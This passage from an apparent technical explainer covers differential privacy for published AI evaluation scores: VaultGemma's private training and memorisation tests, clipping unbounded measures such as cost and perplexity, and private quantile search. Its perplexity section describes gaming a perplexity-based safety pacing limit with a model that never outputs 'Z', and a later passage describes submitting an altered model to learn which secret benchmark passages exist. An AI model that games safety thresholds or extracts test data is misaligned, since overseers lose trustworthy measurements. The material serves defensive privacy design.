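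The test items still need their own noise. For a pass rate over 1,000 items that do not appear in the training data, the options compare as follows:

| What the developer does | ε for a test item | ε for a training example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds Laplace noise of scale 0.001 to the score | 1 | 1,000 |
| Adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the score | 0.001 | 1, but the score is useless |
| Trains privately at ε = 2 and publishes the exact score | No guarantee | 2 |
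| Trains privately at ε = 2 and adds noise of scale 0.001 to the score | 1 | 2 |

A developer can't apply DP-SGD to a finished model. One who trained a model without it would have to train another, and the published score would then describe the new model.

### VaultGemma

The best-documented example is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. It was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report training it on the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as an earlier model, Gemma 2.

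Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an average of about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Such large batches take a lot of computation, but they reduce the noise in the average gradient because step 4 divides it by the batch size. The team set σ to 0.614, so the noise in each coordinate of that average was about a millionth of the clipping limit.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring datasets differ by blanking out one sequence, which is comparable to removing it, so ε is about 4 under the replacement definition. Since 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, δ is slightly larger than 1/n, where n is the number of sequences. This would be more worrying if the procedure occasionally published a whole record, but Gaussian noise does not fail in that way. The same training run also satisfies a smaller δ at a somewhat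 larger ε.

The choice of unit matters more. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. They add that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers can tell which data belong to which user.

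Sequences also don't match documents one to one, because the team split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Under the conversion for groups of records in *How to DP-fy ML*, seven copies of one sequence have a joint guarantee of only ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009. At that ε, an attacker's odds can shift by a factor of 1.2 million.

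Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested how much the model had memorised, using about a million samples of its training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences, but they did detect some in every non-private Gemma model they compared.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated the test on harder material: 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. In one case, VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string nobody could guess. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose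 to 9.8%.

The two results are compatible, as Dreben argues in *Two numbers from VaultGemma*. Google sampled evenly from text that mostly occurs once, while Diwan and colleagues chose repeated passages, for which a guarantee per sequence is weakest. Neither test shows that the stated ε is wrong. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm how often VaultGemma was trained on each passage, because they had no access to Google's training data. Gemma 2 2B is also twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models tend to memorise more, so privacy may not explain the whole difference between the two models. Dreben also lists unpublished details that outsiders would need in order to check Google's privacy calculation, including the clipping limit and the chance of a sequence entering a batch.

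Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%. Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, scored 39.8%, and the larger GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019, scored 6.0%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, below both Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

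Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma gets more facts wrong than Gemma 3 1B. They asked several models to write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and automatically checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data predated all the articles.

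A privately trained model that knows less may look safer on a test of dangerous knowledge, so a developer can't present its score as that of the non-private product.

### Private fine-tuning and split training sets

Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private pretraining because the developer starts with an existing model and uses DP-SGD only for the last stage of training, for example on a hospital's letters. Google also supports this approach, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow for protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction.

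The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised personal information during pretraining, which private fine-tuning does not erase. They also warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. The pretraining and fine-tuning data may also overlap. If a patient's letter is on a public website as well as in the hospital's files, the stated ε covers only the hospital's copy. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* that overlaps and other dependencies between the two datasets can undermine privacy despite the formal guarantee.

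Private fine-tuning can also keep a model from learning the new facts it is being trained on. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles whose topics included AI products it could not have known about. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims about those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning with ε = 8 gave 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

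Another remedy leaves the training procedure unchanged. The developer splits the training data into m parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, runs the test on every model and publishes the average score with noise. Each training example belongs to one part, so replacing it changes only one model and moves the average by at most 1/m. With 250 parts and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0057, slightly less than the sampling error of 0.0063 in the 4.2% example. The same noise protects each of the 1,000 test items at ε = 0.25.

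However, this average describes models that nobody will deploy, each trained on a 250th of the data. The deployed model might have a higher violation rate because it has learned more dangerous knowledge, or a lower one because it was trained on more examples of refusals.

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) gets closer to a usable model. It trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, then trains a "student" on public examples that the teachers have labelled by a noisy vote. The developer releases the student, so the student's scores describe the real product. The original experiments used 250 teachers to classify small images. *How to DP-fy ML* judges the method prohibitively expensive for very large models and says it is unclear whether voting can work for models that generate text. For a safety score, splitting the data makes most sense when the models are small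 and the developer wants to know the general effect of a kind of training, such as whether fine-tuning on customer conversations tends to weaken refusals.

### How much one score can reveal

A developer may reply that these remedies are out of proportion to the risk. A pass rate over 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂(1,001) ≈ 9.97 bits of information about anything, including the training data. It usually carries less; if readers already expect about 42 violations, with a standard deviation of 6, the exact number gives them fewer than 5 bits.

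This limit protects long secrets. Suppose the training data contain a random 12-digit account number. An attacker has one best guess for each of the 1,001 possible scores, and before publication each guess had a 10⁻¹² chance of being right. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most 1,001 × 10⁻¹², or about one in a billion, even if someone designed the test to reveal the number.

Experiments with differentially private training also suggest that recovering whole records is hard. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) notes that DP-SGD has stopped leading reconstruction attacks even with ε between 100 and a billion. Those attacks had access to much more information than a single score.

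Access to the model usually leaks far more than the score does. VaultGemma chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 256,000, so one token of output can carry up to 18 bits, nearly twice the limit for the pass rate. If the developer has released the weights and chose the test items without reference to the training data, the score adds nothing to what the weights already reveal about training examples, because the developer computed it from those weights.

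This is a good argument when the published score is one pass rate on prompts unrelated to the training data, and a developer who makes it can reasonably publish without private training. But it does not justify claiming a differential privacy guarantee for the training examples.

The argument weakens as the number of scores grows. Violation rates for 100 policies could together carry up to 997 bits, enough in principle to encode 125 characters of text, though ordinary rates would carry far less about any one document. An average log-loss printed to fifteen decimal places also has vastly more than 1,001 possible values.

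### Tests aimed at the training data

Ten bits are more than enough to reveal whether a particular document was in the training data, which takes only one bit. An attacker could plant a document that pairs a meaningless phrase with a response no model would otherwise give, then supply a test of 1,000 prompts that all contain the phrase. A model that has learned the pairing will give the response nearly every time, and a model trained without the document will almost never give it. Noise of scale 0.001 is too small to hide the difference between a rate near 100% and a rate near 0%. A guarantee that the score multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most 1,001 gives no protection here, because that chance starts at one half.

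Private training does limit this attack. If presence and absence are equally likely, the attacker faces the same limit as the gambler with even odds, which was 73% at ε = 1. At VaultGemma's ε = 2, the limit is 88%, ignoring δ. These limits apply to one planted sequence, but an attacker who can plant one can probably plant several.

The attacker needs some control over both the training data and the test, which is unusual but possible for a benchmark's author who also publishes text online. One document in a pretraining set will rarely change a pass rate, because language models almost never memorise passages they have seen once. Prediction error can reveal smaller effects, as it did when the training data included a single copy of the test set in the contamination experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues.

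The attacker also has to know what the score would have been without the document. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including an example in training. Measuring it properly means training repeatedly with and without the example, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Planting many examples in a single run takes less, but the examples can interfere with one another. Comparing known training examples with fresh text after training takes less still, but the two kinds of text may differ in other ways. A bizarre response to a meaningless phrase avoids most of this difficulty, because the attacker can safely assume that the response rate would be close to zero without the document.

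Some evaluations use training examples as test items. Measurements of memorisation do this by design, and a developer might also test a model on the conversations used to fine-tune it. Each training example then affects the result both through the model's weights and through the example's own score. The post-processing guarantee does not cover the result, because the evaluator has used the original data again.

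Releasing the weights doesn't make such a score harmless either. Suppose a hospital publishes a model fine-tuned on 1,000 patient letters and reports that the model can complete 3 of them word for word. If one patient withdraws and the hospital then reports that the same model completes 2 of the other 999, a differencing attack reveals that the model can recite the withdrawn letter. The attacker can then start trying likely opening lines.

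VaultGemma's memorisation test falls into this category. Its result is a statistic about training text, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues describe adding noise to the gradients but not to this figure, so the guarantee of ε ≤ 2 does not cover it. The leak is surely tiny, and it would have been easy to prevent. Once the weights are private, a sample can further affect the rate only through its own score, which shifts the rate by one part in a million. Laplace noise of that scale would protect the score at ε = 1, and the two guarantees would add up to an ε of about 5 under the replacement definition. Without private training, the sensitivity would be 1 again, and enough noise to protect a sample would make the rate useless.

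The guarantee for test items can fail for a similar reason. If the training data includes test prompts, replacing one of them may change the model and therefore every score, so the sensitivity of 1/n no longer holds. VaultGemma's developers filtered known evaluation sets out of their training data. A developer who adds noise to a secret test's score needs to filter out that test's prompts too, because the noise is calculated as if the model had never trained on them.

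## Why scores without limits break the calculation

The amount of noise needed to protect a test item depends on the lower limit a and upper limit b of the scores. Pass/fail results and rubric grades have both limits. Many other measures have only a lower limit or none at all, so b in the sensitivity formula (b − a)/n has no value.

### Which measures have limits

| Measure | Lowest value | Highest value | What could limit it |
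|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | 1 | Already limited |
| Rubric grade from 0 to 10 | 0 | 10 | Already limited |
| Log loss | 0 | None | A smallest allowed probability |
| Perplexity | 1 | None | A smallest allowed probability |
| Reward-model score | None | None | Counting wins against a fixed response instead |
| Tokens used | 0 | None | A token cap |
| Cost | 0 | None | A token cap and fixed prices |
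| Completion time | 0 | None | A time limit |

The design of a test can set a limit on some measures. Suppose a developer stops every agent after 30 minutes and records a time of 30 for each run it stopped. Over 1,000 tasks, the sensitivity of the mean is then 0.03 minutes, or 1.8 seconds. The developer has to apply the limit to the number that enters the average, because a slow shutdown could put 47 minutes in the log. The published mean is also lower than it would have been if every agent had been allowed to finish.

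A token cap works the same way. It also limits cost, provided that prices are fixed and the agent cannot incur other charges, such as paid searches. High caps add a lot of noise. With a cap of 1 million tokens per task, 1,000 tasks and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 1,000 tokens even if a typical task takes only 2,000.

Such a cap doesn't help with a reward model, a neural network trained to rate responses roughly as people would, because its ratings can be any positive or negative number. The developer can instead compare each response with a fixed reference response and publish the share that got a higher rating. Each comparison then counts as 0 or 1, but readers no longer learn how much better the responses were.

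### Perplexity as a published statistic

AI companies have recently begun publishing their models' perplexity. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Developers would commit to perplexity limits and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity, which does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

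Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for every token in the text and averages the log losses, which are −ln p for each probability p. This average is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens.

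The log loss of a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 13.8 if the probability was one in a million. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, and at exactly 0 it is infinite. One such token makes the whole average infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could exploit this to get around a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never outputs the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity, so it would look extremely weak.

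An ordinary language model never assigns a probability of exactly 0, because it calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Every loss is therefore finite, but the losses have no upper limit if the logits can be arbitrarily far apart. Some models keep their logits within a fixed range. If the range is −30 to 30 and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, the loss cannot exceed 60 + ln 256,000, or about 72.5. An evaluator can also limit the loss by setting a minimum probability, as contest organisers do when they forbid values below 10⁻¹⁵. But an evaluator who keeps only the model's 50 most likely tokens at each step sets the probability of all the others to 0, which makes infinite losses possible.

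Even when scores have a limit, the noise can be larger than the change being measured. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed set of held-out data from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Suppose the set contained 1,000 files, each figure was a plain average of the files' losses, and OpenAI wanted to protect every file at ε = 1. With the 10⁻¹⁵ floor, a file's loss could be as high as 34.5, so the noise on one model's figure would have a standard deviation of 0.049, more than twice the annual change in the slower period. Since each file affects all 13 figures, publishing the whole series would raise the standard deviation to 0.52, even with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁶. That is more than twice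 the total improvement since 2022, which is about 0.2 at those rates.

OpenAI would need about 105,000 files to reduce the noise to 0.005. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

This kind of noise would protect the files but not the trend. Pachocki hesitated to publish because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it aims to keep the overall result readable. However, competitors can't infer much from the level of the curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

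### Why the sensitivity is infinite

Take any dataset D of n scores with no upper limit, and any positive number K. Make a neighbouring dataset D′ by replacing the first score, x₁, with x₁ + nK. The other scores cancel, so

|mean(D) − mean(D′)| = |x₁ − (x₁ + nK)| / n = K.

K can be as large as we like, so the change has no finite upper limit and the global sensitivity is infinite. A larger test does not help, because the replacement score can grow with n. A lower limit of 0 does not help either, because the proof only requires raising a score.

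The Laplace mechanism would need noise of infinite scale, and any other noise whose distribution is fixed in advance also fails. For any such distribution, the noise is smaller than some fixed distance T at least 99% of the time. Let S be the set of figures within T of mean(D). When the data are D, the published figure lands in S with probability at least 0.99. When the data are D′, it lands in S only if the noise is larger than K − T, which becomes vanishingly unlikely as K grows. The inequality in the definition of differential privacy can therefore hold for every K only if δ is at least 0.99, which is too large to give any meaningful protection.

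Smooth sensitivity made it possible to publish the AUC, but it doesn't work for the mean or median of unbounded scores. Avella-Medina and Brunel (2019), in *Differentially private sub-Gaussian location estimators*, note that the mean's local sensitivity is already infinite, since replacing one score can move the mean of any dataset arbitrarily far. The median's local sensitivity is the larger of the gaps between the middle score and the scores on either side, which is often tiny. But its smooth sensitivity is also infinite, because some datasets have an arbitrarily wide gap in the middle, and the discount factor for their distance from the real data is never smaller than e^(−βn), a fixed positive number.

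### Four kinds of tail

Scores without limits may still cluster closely around their mean. Statisticians describe how closely with conditions on the tails of the distribution, and the best known is the sub-Gaussian condition. A score X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[e^(λ(X − μ))] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ,

where E denotes the average over the distribution. For a normal distribution the two sides are equal and σ is the standard deviation. For other distributions, σ is at least as large as the standard deviation.

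To see what this implies about extreme scores, take a positive λ. If X exceeds μ by t or more, then e^(λ(X − μ)) is at least e^(λt). A positive quantity with average A reaches a level L with probability at most A/L, so the probability that X exceeds μ by t or more is at most e^(λ²σ²/2 − λt). This is smallest when λ = t/σ². The same argument works below the mean, which gives

Pr[|X − μ| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−t²/(2σ²)).

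Every score bounded between a and b is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most (b − a)/2. Some sub-Gaussian scores have no limits, such as those that follow a normal distribution. Reward-model scores would be another example if their distribution were close to normal.

A sub-exponential score satisfies an inequality of the same form, but only for λ near 0. Its tails may fall as slowly as e^(−t/s) for some constant s. Log loss is sub-exponential when the model's probabilities are accurate. If there are k possible answers, those the model gives a probability of q or less have a combined probability of at most kq, so the correct answer is among them with probability at most kq. Setting q = e^(−t) shows that the loss reaches t with probability at most k × e^(−t). The tail can be heavier if the model is confidently wrong more often than its probabilities imply.

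In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a given score falls more slowly than any exponential as that score increases. Completion time without a limit is probably heavy-tailed, because most runs may finish quickly while an agent stuck in a loop continues until someone stops it.

| Class | Evaluation measure | Chance of a score more than 10 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
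| Bounded | Pass/fail, with a 4.2% violation rate | 0 |
| Sub-Gaussian without limits | Reward-model score, if normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Sub-exponential | Log loss, if exponential | 1 in 60,000 |
| Heavy-tailed | Completion time, if the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t³ | 1 in 1,050 |

The assumed class of score distributions affects accuracy even without added noise. For 1,000 sub-Gaussian scores with σ = 1, the sample mean falls within 0.12 of the true mean in all but one test in a thousand, according to a bound that Avella-Medina and Brunel quote. If the scores are known only to have finite variance, the corresponding error is on the order of 1.4.

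### Likely data and possible data

A tail condition describes how often extreme scores occur, but the differential privacy inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unlikely.

Suppose scores are normal with mean 0 and σ = 1. The highest of 1,000 such scores exceeds √(2 ln 1,000), or about 3.7, in only roughly one test in ten. A developer therefore treats −3.7 and 3.7 as the limits but does not enforce them. The sensitivity appears to be 7.4/1,000, so at ε = 1 the developer uses Laplace noise with a scale of 0.0074.

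Replacing a score of 0 with a score of 1,000 moves the mean by 1, which is about 135 noise scales, so the guarantee for this pair of datasets is ε = 135. In general, replacing a score with another at distance d gives ε = d/7.4, so small overshoots do little harm. Swapping a 0 for a 4.5, for example, stays well within the stated guarantee. But a reader could detect a score of 1,000 without knowing any of the other scores. The mean of 1,000 ordinary scores has a sampling error of 0.032, so a published figure near 1 is very unlikely to have another explanation.

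The same problem arises when analysts fit a line to data, for instance to predict a model's score from its size. Milionis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2022) say in *Differentially Private Regression with Unbounded Covariates* that earlier private methods for fitting a line all assumed limits on the inputs, and so lost their guarantee when the inputs were normally distributed. Their method assumes limits on the mean and spread of the distribution but none on any individual input. Dong and Ge (2026) write in *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy* that the common strategy for means is to estimate where most of the data lie and clip every value to that range.

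Accuracy can reasonably depend on an assumption about likely data. If the assumption is wrong, the published mean is a poor estimate, and the developer can run a better test. But if the privacy guarantee also depends on that assumption, an error exposes the record, and a later test can't undo that.

### If the extreme record will never occur

A developer may object that a score of 1,000 will never occur, because its probability under the normal distribution is around e^(−500,000).

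If the test cannot produce such a score, because a cap stops the run or the software rejects the value, then the scores have limits, and the developer should state them and calculate the noise from them. If the score is possible but improbable, a weaker guarantee remains, called random differential privacy. When the old score and its replacement are drawn independently from the normal distribution, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so they differ by more than 7.4 with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. For all other replacements, the guarantee of ε = 1 holds whatever the remaining 999 scores are.

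The risk is distributed across records differently than with an ordinary δ, even though the number looks acceptable. When Gaussian noise is calibrated to a true limit, δ covers unlucky draws of the noise and caps the risk for every record. Here the failures always fall on records with unusual scores, which may be the ones that most need protection. In a private codebase, for example, a file that contains a secret key will tend to have a high log loss. Any model's log loss on a random hexadecimal key averages at least ln 16 ≈ 2.77 per character, while ordinary code is much easier for a good model to predict.

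The developer also can't verify the assumption from the scores. Suppose one item in 10,000 scores 1,000 and the rest are normal. About 90% of tests with 1,000 items would contain no such item, and their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1, although the true value is about 10.

Someone may also produce an extreme score on purpose. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for measuring every leading company's perplexity. Suppose that dataset contains 1,000 secret passages. Losses normally span a range of 7.4, so the third party adds noise of scale 0.0074 to each model's average loss. A company that suspects a particular passage is in the dataset could submit a model altered to have a loss of 1,000 on that passage and ordinary losses on everything else. If the published average is about 1 higher than expected, the passage is in the dataset,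 and the company can train its next model on it.

Running the test items separately would prevent the attack on the face-recognition benchmark but not this one, because here the signal is the passage's own score. An enforced limit on the losses would prevent it. If the third party clipped every loss to a range of 7.4 before averaging, the altered model could move the average by at most 0.0074, the change that the noise was designed to hide.

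## Clipping scores and choosing the limits privately

If a score has no upper limit, the developer can impose one after the test. With limits of $0 and $50, for example, a task that cost $340 counts as $50. The mean of the clipped scores has a finite sensitivity, so the Laplace mechanism works again, but the published figure describes the clipped scores, not the original ones.

### The noisy clipped mean

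The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the limits a and b without looking at the scores.
2. Replace every score below a with a, and every score above b with b.
3. Average the n clipped scores.
4. Add Laplace noise of scale (b − a)/(nε) and publish the result.

Every clipped score lies between a and b, so the proof for scores with natural limits applies unchanged, without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. An agent with a million-dollar bill affects the result no more than one with a bill of exactly b.

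This holds only if the software assigns a number to every item. Many clipping functions leave the value "not a number" unchanged, and one such value makes the whole average "not a number", which reveals that the test contains a failed run. The developer should decide in advance what score a failed run gets.

Badly chosen limits make the published mean inaccurate but do not weaken the privacy guarantee. If tasks cost $10 on average and the developer sets the upper limit b at $1, the published mean will be slightly below $1.

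### How the limit affects the error

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks whose costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10. The chance that a task costs more than t dollars is e^(−t/10), so about one task in 150 costs more than $50. The developer clips the costs to the range from 0 to C and uses ε = 1.

Clipping lowers the expected mean by the share of tasks costing more than C, times their average excess over C. With exponential costs, that average excess is $10 whatever C is, so the bias is −10e^(−C/10). Mahpud and Sheffet (2025) use the same expression in *Differentially Private Learning of Exponential Distributions* to bound the bias of a noisy clipped mean. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × C/1,000.

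| C | Clipping bias | Standard deviation of the noise | Bias and noise combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −1.353 | 0.028 | 1.354 |
| $50 | −0.067 | 0.071 | 0.098 |
| $60 | −0.025 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| $100 | −0.0005 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

(All errors are in dollars. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares.)

The combined error is smallest, at 0.087, when C is about $57. That limit clips the scores of only three or four of the 1,000 tasks. The sampling error of the mean is 10/√1,000 = 0.32, more than three times as large as the combined error, so a developer who chooses C well loses very little accuracy. But with C = $20, the bias is four times the sampling error.

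Clipping also makes the mean slightly less variable, because it caps the most extreme scores. For estimating the long-run average cost of such tasks, this lowers the best C to about $51. The total error, including sampling error, is 0.32 at either limit.

The best limit changes slowly with the size of the test. With 100,000 tasks it would be about $100, which is still less than twice as high. With 1,000 tasks and ε = 0.1, it would be $36, because the added noise makes it worth accepting more bias from a lower limit.

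*Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2024) proves a general version of this breakdown into clipping bias, sampling error and noise. A developer can use this result to calculate a limit from a rough estimate of the mean, an upper bound on the variance and a bound on how quickly the tails fall. Some bias is unavoidable for any choice of C without further assumptions about the scores.

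### Fixing the limit in advance

The simplest option is to choose the clipping limit C before the test, based on information that does not depend on the test's scores, such as a price list or a pilot on other tasks. This uses none of the privacy budget.

Guessing the clipping limit too high is safer than guessing it too low. In the example, doubling the limit from $57 to $114 raises the total error from 0.32 to 0.35, while halving it raises the total error to 0.63. But a limit that is far too high also causes a large error. At C = $1,000, the noise alone has a standard deviation of $1.41.

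The bias from clipping also depends on the shape of the distribution. If every task costs at least $5 and the chance of a cost above t is 25/t², the mean is still $10, but the tail is much heavier than an exponential tail. Clipping at $57 then lowers the mean by $0.44, 13 times the bias for exponential costs.

Clipping two models' scores at the same limit can still bias the difference between their means. If one model's costs per task are exponentially distributed with a mean of $10 and another's with a mean of $20, a limit of $50 lowers the first mean by $0.07 and the second by $1.64. The second model then appears to cost $8.43 more per task, when the true difference is $10.

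### Using public data

Scores from a similar public test can help the developer choose C without using any of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments* (Cao, Bi and Zhang, 2026) gives a rule for doing this that handles records with several numbers, such as the cost, duration and token count of each task.

The developer first calculates a second-moment matrix from a small public sample. This matrix contains the average square of each number and the average product of each pair. The developer uses it to rescale the private records so that they spread about equally in every direction, then shortens any record whose length exceeds

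√(d × (1 + ln(2n/η))),

where d is the count of numbers in each record, n is the number of private records and η is a small probability of failure. The private data play no part in setting this limit.

When each record has one number, rescaling means dividing each score by the root mean square of the public scores. For exponential costs with a mean of $10, the root mean square is $14.14. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.05, the limit is 3.41 times that, or $48, which is close to the best limit. The close match is partly luck, because the theory is for sub-Gaussian data and exponential costs have heavier tails.

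Cao and colleagues tested the method on regression, not on mean scores. They predicted the quality of white wines from 11 chemical measurements, treating 245 of the 4,898 wines as public, and the output of a power plant, treating 192 of the 9,568 records as public. In both cases, their private estimates were closer to the non-private estimates than were those from a method that used only private data. They also fitted a logistic regression to records of a bank's marketing calls. Without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), the ordinary private method failed to converge, but theirs succeeded.

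The public records in these real-data experiments came from the same datasets as the private ones. Developers of safety tests will rarely have such well-matched records, because public tasks are often older or easier than secret ones. If the public tasks cost half as much on average, the rule would set C at $24 and the bias would be −$0.90, but the privacy guarantee would still hold.

### Why the limit itself can leak

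Even if no public data resemble the test, sorting the private scores and clipping at, say, the 99th percentile breaks the privacy guarantee, whether or not the developer reveals the limit C.

In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this for a system Google uses to study how people use its AI products. The system counts the people in various groups and limits how many groups each person can contribute to. Suppose it set this limit at the exact 83rd percentile of the number of groups per person.

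Alice belongs either to a group called "normal" or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes her encrypted record with 99 fake ones, of which 82 belong only to "normal" and 17 belong to both groups. Each record's value is the number of groups it belongs to, and the limit is the 83rd-lowest value, which always equals Alice's own. If she belongs to one group, 83 of the 100 records have the value 1, so the limit is 1. If she belongs to both, only 82 records have the value 1, so the limit is 2.

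Keeping the limit secret does not help, because the system scales its noise to the limit. The noise is twice as large if Alice belongs to both groups. The attacker knows what the fake records contributed, so they can subtract that from the published totals and examine the remaining noise.

Suppose the noise has a Laplace distribution with scale 1 or 2, depending on Alice's data. A value of 10 is then 74 times as likely under the wider distribution. This ratio grows without limit as the value increases, so no finite ε describes Alice's protection. Values that large are rare, but an attacker who sees many totals can also combine weaker evidence from each.

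A contractor who wrote 999 of an evaluation's 1,000 tasks and knows their costs would be in the same position as this attacker.

### Finding a quantile privately

The developer can still use the private scores to choose C if the search is differentially private. The usual target is a high quantile, a value that a given share of the scores fall below. For the exponential task costs, the 0.99-quantile is $46.

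Quantiles, including the median, can have very large sensitivity. But the number of scores below a fixed candidate value changes by at most 1 when one item changes, however large the new score is. *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (Durfee, 2023) uses these counts in a search that needs a lower limit on the scores but no upper limit.

To find the 0.99-quantile of 1,000 costs with ε = 1, the developer can proceed as follows:

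1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2 to the target count of 990. Keep this noisy threshold secret and use it throughout the search.
2. Choose a first candidate just above 0.
3. Count the tasks that cost less than the candidate, and add fresh Laplace noise of scale 2 to the count.
4. If the noisy count is at least as high as the noisy threshold, stop and use the candidate as C. Otherwise, raise the candidate by about 1% and go back to step 3.

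Durfee's algorithm adds 1 to every score, raises the candidate limit from 1 by a fixed percentage at each step, and subtracts 1 at the end. This lets the candidates start near 0 and still grow quickly. At 1% per step, the algorithm reaches $46 after nearly 400 comparisons.

Publishing 400 noisy counts would normally use 400 times as much of the privacy budget as publishing one. This search uses as much as publishing two noisy numbers, because it reveals only where it stopped.

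To see why, suppose someone replaces a task with a cheaper one. Some counts rise by 1 and the rest stay the same. If the noise on the threshold were also 1 higher, every count that used to fall short would still fall short. If the noise on the final count were 1 higher too, that count would still reach the threshold, and the search would stop at the same candidate. Raising Laplace noise of scale 2 by 1 changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^(1/2), so the two changes together contribute at most a factor of e, which is the guarantee for ε = 1. If the new task is more expensive, the counts can only fall, and only the noise on the final count needs to change.

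The search and the noisy mean both use the private scores, so they must share the privacy budget. If the developer gives each ε = 0.5, the noise in the search has a scale of 4, and at any of hundreds of steps it can push a count over the threshold too early. By a rough calculation, the search typically stops near $42 and the total error is about 0.37. A limit of $100 fixed in advance would give an error of 0.35. For a test of this size, a private search is worthwhile mainly when nobody can guess the scale of the costs, and it becomes more worthwhile as the number of items grows.

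### How well the searches work

*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2020) describes another common method, which sorts the scores and picks one of the gaps between neighbouring scores at random. Gaps close to the target quantile are more likely to be picked, but so are wide gaps. The method needs an upper limit on the scores, and the gap between the highest score and that limit can be very wide.

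Durfee compared the methods on samples of 1,000 records, using ε for the search and another ε for the clipped sum. The data were book ratings, page counts, people's ages and weekly working hours. Durfee set an upper limit of 10,000 for the rival methods on every dataset, since an analyst may not know the right scale. The rival methods also had the advantage of using whichever of five quantiles worked best, while Durfee's search always used the 0.99 quantile.

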